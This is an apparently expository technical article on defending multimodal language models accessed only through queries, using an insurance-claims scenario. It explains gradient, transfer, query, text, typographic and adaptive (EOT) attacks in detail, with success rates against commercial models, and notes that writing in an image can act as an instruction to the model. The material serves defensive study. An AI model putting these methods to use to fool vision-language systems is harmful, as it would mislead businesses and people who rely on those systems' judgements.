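# Defending a multimodal language model with query access only

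## What the defender can see and do

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and replies in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. As with older image classifiers, an attacker can change the model's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial input. Careful edits to the text can do similar damage. The strongest known defences change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so many organisations that depend on these models cannot apply them because they do not hold the parameters.

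An insurer might use a commercial model to help sort motor claims. A customer uploads a photograph of a damaged car and types a description, and the insurer's software sends both to the model and asks whether they match. One candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which accepts text and images and outputs only text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The insurer sends requests through an interface, pays for each one and gets an answer back. It cannot read the model's parameters or compute gradients, the derivatives that show how the output would respond to a small change in the input or the parameters. A dishonest customer has a motive to upload a photograph with changes crafted to make the model accept a scratched car as a write-off.

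Any defence the insurer adds has to run in its own code, before it sends the request or after it receives the answer. This code is called a wrapper, and the model inside it is the protected model. A black-box defence is one built and run without using the protected model's parameters, gradients or structure.

### Inside the model

A multimodal language model usually has three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns them into a list of vectors. A connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the text and produces the answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time.

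*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) mainly tests LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors. The encoder takes a 336-by-336-pixel image and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 14-pixel squares, or 576 patches. The language model is Vicuna-7B. Reusing a public encoder is common practice, but *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) points out that the finished system inherits the encoder's weaknesses, so an image that fools the encoder on its own can also mislead the rest of the system.

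Commercial providers publish much less about their models, but a customer can infer part of the image grid from the pricing rules. OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra's images by the patch, a 32-pixel square, so a 1024-by-1024-pixel image comes to 1,024 patches. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives a patch size of 28 pixels. Both companies also shrink large images before the model processes them. For its newer models, Anthropic picks the largest size that keeps the longer side within 2,576 pixels and the whole image within 4,784 patches. If a defender cleans or alters an image before it is resized, the resizing changes the pixels that the defence produced. The insurer therefore does better to resize each photograph to fit the limits before applying its defence.

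Attackers favour images partly because there are so many values to change. LLaVA's small input picture holds 338,688 colour values, and an attacker can alter every one of them slightly without any visible effect. The larger reason is that pixel values are, for practical purposes, continuous, so an attacker with gradients can find which direction helps for each pixel, take a tiny step, and repeat. Text can't be adjusted this gradually because each token has to be one of the fixed entries in the model's vocabulary, whereas the vectors that come out of the connector need not match any word. Malik and colleagues accordingly treat images as far more open to manipulation than text. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterise in detail, 58 involve images or video, though that count shows where researchers have looked and is weaker evidence than a comparison of the two channels would be.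 Text remains a real route for attack, especially where the attacker is also the user and has no need to hide the edits from anyone.

### A formal definition of the attack

Write $f$ for the model, $I$ for the image, $T$ for the text and $y$ for the correct answer. The attacker replaces $I$ with $I' = I + \delta$ and $T$ with an edited version $T'$, within two limits:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_I, \qquad d(T, T') \le \varepsilon_T.$$

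The first expression is the largest change to any colour value, and $\varepsilon_I$ is the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight steps. The second expression counts edits to the text, such as replaced words or characters. It is a looser measure, since changing one word can be harmless or can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

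The attacker also needs a measure of how far the model is from a given answer. The standard choice is the loss

$$L(I, T; y) = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I, T),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to it, given the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model finds $y$ likely. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer and therefore makes the loss on the correct one as large as possible. A targeted attacker has a particular answer $\hat{y}$ in mind, perhaps "severe structural damage", and makes the loss on that answer as small as possible:

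$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\delta,\,T'} L(I', T'; y), \qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\delta,\,T'} L(I', T'; \hat{y}).$$

*CoDefend* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which describes a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, prints a minimum for both the targeted and untargeted cases. The minimum must be a mistake in the untargeted case, because minimising the loss on $y$ would push the model towards the answer it already gives. Malik and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both print a maximum there.

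Jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to produce content its developer has trained it to refuse, fit this scheme only roughly. Zhu and colleagues classify them as targeted attacks. Jain and colleagues give them a separate objective, the probability that the output contains harmful content in any wording. This objective is closer to what an attacker wants, but a person or an automated system must judge which outputs are harmful, so the attack's measured success depends on that judge.

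### Scoring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the result the attacker wanted, under a stated scoring rule. It suits targeted attacks, where the output can be checked for the attacker's phrase, and Zhu and colleagues report it only for those. A defense can lower this rate without restoring correct answers. In one of their tests on the open model BLIP-2, an older cleaning method cut the success rate on captions from 95.36% to zero, but accuracy on questions about the attacked images went from 37.09% to 36.42%.

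For that reason, most studies also measure the quality of answers on both attacked and unattacked inputs. Clean performance is the quality on unattacked inputs with the defence switched on. A wrapper that blurred every image into a grey square would stop all image attacks but leave almost no clean performance.

Most of this measurement uses three scores, including VQA accuracy and CIDEr. VQA (visual question answering) accuracy compares the model's short answer with answers from a panel of people, usually ten per question. In its common form, an answer gets full credit if at least three people gave it, and a third of a point per person if fewer did. CIDEr scores a caption by counting the runs of one to four words it shares with captions written by people. It gives more weight to runs that are rare across the whole collection, so "a red tow truck" counts for more than "in front of". On the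 usual scale, a CIDEr score can exceed 100.

The CLIP score is the similarity between two vectors that CLIP produces, originally one from an image and one from its caption. Zhu and colleagues describe theirs only as a measure of semantic similarity, without a formula, and report values around 93 for unattacked images. Raw similarities between an image and a fitting caption tend to lie near 0.3, or 30 when multiplied by 100, so they were probably comparing two pieces of text. Their scores can be compared across rows of their own tables but not with I-to-T scores from other papers, which are a different quantity.

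Malik and colleagues' results for undefended LLaVA illustrate the range of scores. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, its CIDEr score fell from 121.30 on clean images to 12.86 under an attack with a budget of 4/255 and 6.34 at 8/255. A stronger attack at 8/255 lowered it to 1.63. On the question set VQAv2, accuracy fell from 75.46% on clean images to 26.34% under the ordinary attack at 8/255 and to zero under the stronger one.

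### The defender's problem

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, asked whether a defender can use only input-output queries to a model $f$ to develop a defensive operation $R$, so that the protected version $R(f)$ withstands adversarial inputs. They had image classifiers and image reconstruction in mind, but the question carries over well to multimodal language models. They wanted to protect the owner's privacy, since details of a model can help outsiders recover its training data, and to avoid the cost of retraining, since a hospital group with a separate model for each disease cannot retrain them all.

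The formulation rules out adversarial training at once. That method generates attacks during training and teaches the model to answer correctly in spite of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(I,T,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(I+\delta, T; y) \Big].$$

The inner step searches for the worst change to each image, normally using gradients, and the outer step changes the parameters $\theta$. The insurer can do neither. Like any customer of a commercial model, it also cannot replace the image encoder with a more robust one. This limitation matters more, because most of the benefit that Malik and colleagues found in LLaVA came from replacing the encoder. They used an encoder that had been adversarially trained on web-scale image and text data, and trained the rest of the model around it. Under their strongest attack, the average CIDEr score rose from 1.09 to 41.57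 and average VQA accuracy rose from zero to 25.92%. Adversarial training of the connector and language model as well raised these figures to 43.5 and 30.2%. With the ordinary encoder, adversarial training lowered average CIDEr on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the strong attack were still zero.

With query access only, the defender can use any defense that leaves the model $f$ unchanged. Zhang and colleagues put a trainable component $D$ in front of the model, so that the protected version computes $f(D(x))$ for an input $x$. A wrapper around a multimodal language model can also rewrite the text, send several versions of the same image and compare the replies, check an answer before passing it on, or reject a suspicious request.

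It is less clear whether the defender may use a surrogate model, an open model that stands in for the closed one while the defence is being built. Zhang and colleagues exclude surrogates. They argue that the defender must know the protected model's type and task to choose a suitable one, and that a firm without medical expertise could hardly do so for a diagnostic system. Reconstructing the model from its answers takes a very large number of queries, even for handwritten digit recognition. The argument is weaker for multimodal language models, because anyone can download several general-purpose ones with the three-part design. Zhu and colleagues use two open models, BLIP and BLIP-2, to optimise the text side of their defence. This is allowed under the definition of a black-box defence given above, but only a test on the protected model can show whether a component that works on the surrogate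 also works there.

### Three meanings of "black-box"

Papers use "black-box" for three different situations. Zhang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues use it when the defender cannot see inside the model, while most writing on attacks uses it when the attacker cannot. Malik and colleagues, who test random noise as a defence, use it for an attacker who has the model's architecture, weights (its parameters) and gradients, and lacks only knowledge of what the user does to the image before the model processes it. A reader who assumes this attacker has only query access will underestimate how much the attacker knows.

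Even within the attack literature the lines move. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish a black-box attacker who receives the model's scores for every possible token from one who receives only the finished text. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) puts access to such scores under "gray-box", along with other partial knowledge. It is safer to ask of each study who knew what:

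| | The defender holds the weights | The defender can only query |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker holds the weights** | A company runs an open model on its own machines and can retrain it. | A firm rents an open model from a hosting company; the attacker downloads the same model. |
| **The attacker knows some parts** | A provider builds its product around a public image encoder. | A firm rents that product and may not know which encoder is inside. |
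| **The attacker can only query** | A provider defends its own closed model. | The insurer and the dishonest customer hold similar accounts with one provider. |

In the top right cell, the attacker can compute exact gradients for a model that the defender can only query. This happens when the defender uses a hosted open model, and it would also happen if someone stole the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues expressly allow for this case. Their defender has limited queries and no inside knowledge, while their attacker may use white-box attacks, which rely on the target's gradients. The middle row is probably more common. Jain and colleagues note that proprietary systems often contain open-source parts, and an attacker who guesses the right encoder has much of what he needs.

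The bottom right cell is less balanced than it looks, because the dishonest customer can open his own account with the provider and practise on $f$ directly, at his own expense and out of the insurer's sight. He cannot use that account to practise on the wrapper.

The table does not cover whether the attacker knows how the wrapper works. Nasr and colleagues assume that he does, in line with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a cryptographic system should remain secure even when its design is public. An attack made with such knowledge is called an adaptive attack. The insurer cannot count on keeping its wrapper secret, because former staff or vendors' advertising may reveal how it works, and a patient attacker can infer a good deal from the service's behaviour.

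### What a query returns, and what it costs

In the simplest case, a query returns only text. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an interface in which a message from the model contains either text or a refusal, and a developer can also request log probabilities. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token, so 0 means certainty and more negative numbers mean less confidence. The setting in Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* provides log probabilities for only the chosen token and between 1 and 20 of the top alternatives at each step, out of a vocabulary of many thousands.

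A defender should not count on getting even log probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's forum, a developer reports that the two newer models don't return them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message returned when a user requests them from a reasoning model. According to Anthropic's own documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets developers reach Claude with OpenAI's software ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field empty.

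The same interface returns one answer per call, and for Claude 4.7 and later models it rejects any temperature below 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and developers often set it to 0 to get nearly the same answer every time. At a temperature of 1, two identical requests can produce different replies. A defender who changes an image slightly and gets a new answer cannot tell from one pair of calls whether the change or chance was responsible, and has to repeat both calls. This is an obstacle for methods that learn from small differences between outputs. For example, Zhang and colleagues' training procedure compares the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its classes, but a commercial model that replies in prose does not provide such probabilities.

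Queries cost money, and the defender uses them at two stages. Build-time queries are calls made to the protected model while someone designs or trains the defence. Calls per answer are the calls needed to serve one user request once the defence is running. A filter that compresses each photograph needs no build-time queries and one call per answer. A component trained on the protected model's replies may need a great many build-time queries but still only one call per answer. A wrapper that takes a vote among ten replies needs ten calls per answer but few or no build-time queries.

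At Anthropic's rate for Claude Opus 5.5, a thousand images of 1000 by 1000 pixels cost about $5.18, before any charge for text. A million build-time queries with such images would be a one-time cost of about $5,180. Making ten calls per answer instead of one would add about $47 per thousand claims, so the extra calls would cost the insurer the same $5,180 after about 111,000 claims, and more with every claim after that. Rate limits constrain both build-time queries and extra calls per answer. OpenAI counts image tokens towards a customer's tokens-per-minute limit, so at ten calls per answer the insurer can process roughly a tenth as many claims in a busy hour. The insurer may also have to pay for the build-time queries again whenever the provider replaces the model, since a component fitted to the old model's answers may not suit the new one.

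## How attackers make adversarial images and text

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the answer and change the image accordingly. An attacker without the weights can run the same calculation on an open model and hope the altered image also fools the target, or send trial images to the target and learn from its replies. A dishonest insurance customer, for example, could use either of these methods, and could also edit the text he submits or add written words to the photograph.

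### Gradient attacks

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts at the clean image or a random point close to it and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value. He moves each value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that helps him, using only the sign of the gradient. Then he pulls any value that has left the perturbation budget back to the edge of it, and starts again:

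$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(I+\delta_k, T; y)\big).$$

The symbol $\Pi_\varepsilon$ stands for projection, which pulls the input back into the budget. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the plus sign with a minus sign and the correct answer $y$ with the answer he wants.

If a colour value starts at 120 and the budget is 8/255, the attack can change it to anything from 112 to 128. With steps of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there because the projection undoes every further step. If the gradient becomes negative along the way, the value decreases.

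Using only the gradient's sign suits this kind of limit because, wherever the loss is nearly linear, the attacker increases it most by moving every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The increase equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. If the average absolute entry over LLaVA's 338,688 colour values were only 0.0005, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 would raise the loss by about 5.3 and make the correct answer about 200 times less likely. The real loss curves, so the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

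PGD's weakness is that the attacker must choose a step size. Steps that are too large jump back and forth across the best point, and steps that are too small stall before they reach it. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein removed this choice with Auto-PGD (APGD), which begins with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still improving. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

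Malik and colleagues used APGD at two strengths. Their ordinary attack runs once for 100 iterations in half precision (16-bit arithmetic) and pushes the model away from one reference answer. Their stronger attack, APGD-Ensemble, uses several reference answers. It sets aside the images on which the model already fails and attacks the rest again in single precision (32-bit arithmetic), which loses less of the gradient to rounding.

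These are the ordinary and stronger attacks that left undefended LLaVA with 26.34% and zero on VQAv2, respectively. The model was the same each time, so the 26.34% remained because the ordinary attack's single run missed attacks that work. Scoring is probably part of the reason, because VQA accuracy can credit several answers and the single run pushes the model away from only one of them, so a model that changes its answer from "sofa" to "couch" may lose no points.

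Two other results support this. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered VQAv2 accuracy only from 28.40% to 26.34%. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, accuracy under the single run rose from 6.20% to 6.52%. Any change that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255, so a perfect attacker could never do worse with the larger budget. The rise therefore shows that the single run fell short of what the larger budget permits. The ensemble reduced accuracy on TextVQA to zero as well.

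How effective a defence appears therefore depends heavily on the attack used to test it, and the measured benefit can be too large or too small. An earlier study found that rewording the prompt made models more robust, but it used the single run. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the ensemble and got only marginal gains on ordinary models. For FARE, a version of the CLIP encoder trained on adversarial images, the single run made the benefit look too small. LLaVA with FARE scored 35.72% on VQAv2 under the single run, about 9 points above ordinary LLaVA. Under the ensemble its score fell to 19.12%, but its lead over ordinary LLaVA grew to 19 points.

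Targeted attacks with full access do even better. Malik and colleagues took 25 COCO photographs, chose three false captions for each and ran APGD for 10,000 iterations. The success rate on ordinary LLaVA approached 100%.

### Transfer attacks

The dishonest customer cannot compute gradients for a closed commercial model, but he can download public image encoders and use them as surrogates. He picks a target picture that shows what he wants the model to see. Then he alters his own photograph until the surrogates produce similar vectors for the two. With surrogate encoders $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ and target picture $I^*$, the basic objective is

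$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\phi_m(I+\delta),\, \phi_m(I^*)\big)\Big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The attacker solves it with signed steps and projection, as in PGD. Neither the user's question nor the target model's answer appears in the formula, so he needs neither the insurer's prompt nor a single call to the protected model.

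The method relies on the fact that encoders trained on similar data represent pictures in partly similar ways. A change that fools several encoders is more likely to exploit something they share, and less likely to exploit a quirk of one. With three versions of CLIP as surrogates, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on 44.5% of images with GPT-5.4, 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. With a single surrogate, it succeeded on 6%, 23% and 14%.

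Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the highest published attack success rates on recent commercial models in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They paired 1,000 photographs with target pictures drawn at random from COCO and optimised each photograph on five open surrogates, with a budget of 16/255. In August 2026 they sent the optimised images to five commercial models and asked for a short description. The attack succeeded on 55.7% of images with GPT-5.6 Luna, 61.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 59.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average was 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack on the same pairs.

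Much of the gain came from matching parts of the images as well as the whole. The basic objective compares one summary vector per image. Jia and colleagues also group the patches of each image and match the groups across the two images, giving less weight to groups that have no good counterpart. In a smaller test on 100 image pairs and six slightly older commercial models, removing this step lowered the success rate from 85.5% to 69.2%.

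Asking the model to reason before it answers gives little protection. Yuan and colleagues compared three models with and without extended reasoning, and the attack's success rate changed from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. They attribute this to the attack corrupting what the model perceives, so that later reasoning starts from the corrupted perception.

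An attacker who doesn't know the target model's internals needs a larger perturbation. Averaged over three commercial models, Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded on 4.0% of images at a budget of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. The white-box attack on LLaVA's captions needed only 4/255, but it had an easier goal, since any wrong caption counted as a success. A change of 16/255 can show up as faint texture in smooth areas such as paintwork, but the insurer never sees the original photograph and may attribute slight grain to a cheap camera.

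Both groups used images of 224 by 224 pixels, well below the sizes at which commercial providers start to shrink an image. Providers would shrink a full-size phone photograph, which might weaken the attack, but the insurer can't rely on this because the customer controls the size of what he uploads.

### What counts as a successful transfer

Yuan and colleagues' paper also reports much lower figures for the same attack, from 3.3% to 15.0% on closed models, because the scoring rule is different. Both groups have the target model describe the attacked image and the target picture, then have GPT-4o rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. GPT-4o is instructed to give 1.0 only to descriptions that are nearly identical in meaning, 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject from different perspectives or with details missing, and 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share only a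 general theme.

Jia and colleagues count a score of at least 0.5 as a success. Yuan and colleagues' main rule is a score above 0.5, and the low figures come from an appendix in which they raise the threshold to 0.9. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind*, use the same kind of judge but count scores of 0.3 or higher, which is how they get a 97% success rate on GPT-5. The table gives average success rates at each threshold.

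| Similarity needed | Yuan and colleagues, six closed models | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, three closed models | Jia and colleagues, five closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85.2% | 84.0% | not reported |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| 0.7 | 42.4% | 32.0% | not reported |
| 0.8 | not reported | 21.3% | not reported |
| 0.9 | 6.8% | not reported | not reported |

The threshold thus accounts for nearly all of the difference between 66.7% and the low figures. At a threshold of 0.5, a gap of about seven points remains, but the averages cover different models. Two models appear in both papers. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack by Jia and colleagues scores 74.4% and the one by Yuan and colleagues scores 72.9%. On GPT-5.4, the scores are 67.2% and 44.5%. Different test conditions are unlikely to explain the GPT-5.4 gap, because both groups also ran three older attacks on these two models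 and got scores within 2.3 points of each other. The comparison is imperfect, since Jia and colleagues gave the older attacks five surrogates and Yuan and colleagues gave them three. Still, the newer attack by Jia and colleagues does seem to be better against GPT-5.4.

A threshold of 0.9 is too strict for most purposes, because two accurate descriptions of the same scene could score below it. A threshold of 0.3 is more defensible than it looks. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three people judge 300 replies without seeing the automatic decision. The majority accepted 77.7% of the replies as matching the target, the 0.3 rule accepted 79.3%, and the majority's decision matched the rule's on 93.7% of replies. Chance matches are also rare. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, four older attacks that hardly ever work on closed models had success rates of 0 to 9% at 0.3, and no more than 1% at 0.5.

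A keyword count gives a further check. Yuan and colleagues' attack got most of the target picture's keywords into the reply for 52% of images on GPT-5.4, 76% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 64% on Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are close to or somewhat above the 0.5 results, so the 0.5 rule is a reasonable basis for comparison.

Yuan and colleagues report that M-Attack, one of the older methods, succeeds on 77.0% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9.0% with the same budget and the same 0.3 threshold. The two tests must have differed in their surrogates, their handling of the images or their access to the model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that their own attack beats the best older method on this model by at least 44 points, but that lead depends on the very low scores they obtained for the older methods.

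None of these thresholds fits the insurer's problem well. A scratched car and a crushed car are the same subject, so descriptions of the two might score 0.5 without any attack. The experiments measure whether an attacker can replace the subject of a picture with another, and raising a damage assessment by one grade could be easier or harder than that.

### Query attacks

A query attacker improves an image step by step from the target's own replies. He cannot compute a gradient, but he can make a zeroth-order estimate, which infers the gradient from differences between outputs at nearby inputs. A well-known way of doing so is SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which James Spall introduced in 1992. The attacker draws a random pattern $\Delta$ with $+1$ or $-1$ for every colour value. He adds a small multiple $c$ of the pattern to his current image $I'$, subtracts the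 same multiple from another copy, and compares the losses:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(I' + c\Delta) - L(I' - c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta.$$

Each estimate takes two calls, however large the image, whereas testing every colour value of LLaVA's input separately in both directions would take 677,376. But a single estimate is almost pure noise, because it uses one measured difference to estimate 338,688 unknown numbers. Getting close to the true gradient requires averaging estimates over many random patterns, which reduces the saving. With $n$ patterns and $N$ colour values, the cosine similarity between the averaged estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{n/(n+N)}$. For 10,000 patterns, or 20,000 calls, the similarity is 0.17.

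An image of LLaVA's size covers a ninth as many of Anthropic's patches as the 1000-by-1000-pixel image priced earlier, so 20,000 calls to Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $11.50, excluding any charge for text. Those calls give the attacker one rough direction in which to change the image. A hundred steps of this quality would take two million calls and cost about $1,150. Attackers reduce this cost by varying coarse patterns instead of separate pixels, or by starting from an image that already transfers fairly well.

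This arithmetic assumes that the attacker can observe the loss, which is usually impossible if the interface returns only text. Two slightly different images mostly produce the same reply, so the attacker usually measures no difference between them. If the model samples its replies at random, they also vary when the image stays the same. Suppose a small change to the image raises the probability of the wanted answer from 10% to 11%. An attacker who sees that answer's log probability can detect the change with one call per image, but one who has to count replies needs about 7,200 calls per image for the difference to reach the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance. Providers that withhold log probabilities therefore make query attacks much harder, but a defender who wants to learn from the model's answers then needs just as many calls to detect the same change.

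An attacker can replace the missing loss with a graded score, such as the similarity between the model's reply and a sentence he wants it to write. AttackVLM, a 2023 method, has a version that refines images this way. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran it on commercial models, and it succeeded on 3% of images with GPT-5, 2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6, even under their lenient 0.3 rule.

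Their own attack uses the model's replies only to map which regions of the photograph the model's reading depends on. It covers one small region at a time with a grey square, asks the model about the result, and notes how much the reply changes. Making the map takes 121 calls per image. The attack gets all its gradients from surrogates and uses the map just to choose where the perturbation should be strongest.

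Without the map, success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 70% to 19%. Querying the target mattered much less. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy drew the map from the replies of an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queried the target, success fell from 97% to 93% on GPT-5, from 85% to 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 70% to 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 100 images per model, the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap on all three models. An attacker who worries that the provider watches for suspicious sequences of queries can therefore skip them and succeed almost as often.

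### Attacks on text, and on text and image together

Text can't be changed in tiny steps along a gradient, so attackers search for changes that work. In the common word-substitution method, the attacker hides each word in turn to find the one that most affects the model's output, has a language model suggest plausible replacements, and keeps the replacement that does the most damage. An attacker with the model's weights can use gradients to shortlist tokens and then test them. This kind of search can produce strings that look like nonsense, which a claims handler reading the description would notice.

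A joint attack changes both inputs. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, study models that match pictures with captions, which are close relatives of the encoders inside multimodal language models. The attacker tries to drive the vectors for a picture and its own caption apart:

$$\min_{\delta,\,T'} \; \cos\big(\phi_I(I+\delta),\, \phi_T(T')\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_I, \;\; d(T,T') \le \varepsilon_T.$$

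Here $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the image and text encoders. In the main experiments, the budget is 2/255 for the image and one replaced word for the caption. The table gives the share of correct image-to-caption matches that each attack broke on the Flickr30k photo dataset. The attacker always used ALBEF to craft the inputs, and the second column shows the results of giving the same inputs to CLIP.

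| Attack | On ALBEF itself | Transferred to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 57.04% | 8.34% |
| One word only | 11.57% | 29.20% |
| Both, made separately | 69.45% | 29.82% |
| Both, made jointly by Ren and colleagues | 94.79% | 52.52% |

With such a small budget, an altered picture works mainly on the model used to make it, but an altered word works just as well on other models. Against CLIP, words chosen with CLIP's own encoders succeeded 28.34% of the time, and words chosen with three other models succeeded 27.12% to 29.57% of the time. This is expected, because word meanings are much the same across models. Limiting the number of edits also doesn't prevent an attack from changing what the caption means. If "dog" becomes "cat", a model is right to stop matching the caption to a picture of a dog, and some of the successes counted here are probably of that kind.

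Earlier attacks changed the text, then the picture, then the text again. Ren and colleagues' method has fewer stages. When they dropped the last stage from one of the earlier attacks, its success rate on CLIP rose from 32.39% to 35.71%, even though it separated the picture and caption vectors less on the surrogate. By the last stage, the original attack was fitting peculiarities of the surrogate.

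VLAttack, from 2023, uses a public pre-trained model to attack a version of it fine-tuned for a particular task. Many companies use such fine-tuned models. The attack disrupts the image's features block by block inside the public model, substitutes words in the text, and alternates between the two when neither change is enough alone.

CroPA, which Haochen Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with prompts that the attacker cannot foresee. An image optimised for one question may fail when the user asks another. CroPA therefore sets two changes against each other during the optimisation. One, $\delta$, alters the image to make the wanted answer likely, and the other, $\eta$, alters the prompt's vectors to make it unlikely:

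$$\min_{\delta} \max_{\eta} \; L(I+\delta,\, T+\eta;\, \hat{y}).$$

The attacker then discards the prompt change and keeps the image, which has had to work against prompts designed to defeat it. The prompt's wording matters less for attacks that only match image features. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four phrasings of a request to describe the picture, and success on each model varied by no more than three points. However, all four asked for much the same thing, so a specific question, such as how deep a dent is, would be a harder test.

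The simplest attack is to put writing in the picture, which needs no optimisation. Multimodal language models read text in images and may treat it as evidence or even as an instruction. OpenAI researchers showed in 2021 that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when a handwritten label saying "iPod" was stuck to it. The customer could leave a printed repair estimate on the bonnet, or add small pale lettering addressed to the model. No perturbation budget applies, since the changed pixels may differ from the original by any amount. The only constraint is that the writing must not look odd to anyone who sees the photograph. The attack also survives most image cleaning, because a defence that removed legible text would also remove number plates and odometer readings.

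### Adaptive attacks: EOT and BPDA

A wrapper that changes the image before it reaches the model can spoil any of the pixel attacks described so far, because the image the attacker optimised is not the one the model receives. An attacker who knows about the wrapper includes it in the optimisation. Two common obstacles are randomness in the wrapper and steps without a usable gradient.

For random behaviour the remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Let $R(I; r)$ be the image after the wrapper has processed it with random choice $r$. The attacker maximises the average loss over all the choices the wrapper might make:

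$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[L\big(R(I+\delta;\, r),\, T;\, y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker doesn't need to know which random choice the wrapper will make for an image, only the range it draws from. At each step, the attacker samples several choices from that range, computes the gradient for each, and updates the image using the average.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a wrapper applies treatment A, B or C with equal probability, and the attacker may change just two colour values by up to eight steps each. Each upward step changes the loss by 0.4 for the first value and 0.2 for the second under A, by −0.5 and 0.2 under B, and by −0.2 and 0.2 under C. The model answers wrongly once the loss rises by 3. An attacker who draws A and optimises for it alone will raise both values. But the average gradient is −0.1 for the first value and 0.2 for the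 second, so an attacker who uses EOT lowers the first and raises the second.

| Change to the two values | Loss change under A | Under B | Under C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8 and +8, optimised for A | +4.8 | −2.4 | 0 | +0.8 |
| −8 and +8, optimised with EOT | −1.6 | +5.6 | +3.2 | +2.4 |

The image optimised for A fools the model under one of the three treatments. The EOT image fools it under two, so it would also fool a majority vote among the three. Even the weaker image is a threat if the insurer lets customers resubmit a photograph, because each upload gets a new random treatment. In three attempts, that image has a 70% chance of fooling the model at least once.

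With thirty draws at each of 100 steps, EOT needs 3,000 gradient calculations where PGD needs 100. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. This much computation is practical for an attacker who has the weights of a modest open model, but a query attacker already needs thousands of calls for one estimate, and thirty times as many is close to impractical. Malik and colleagues added EOT to APGD-Ensemble when they tested random noise as a defence, and they warn that their results do not extend to a fully white-box adaptive attacker.

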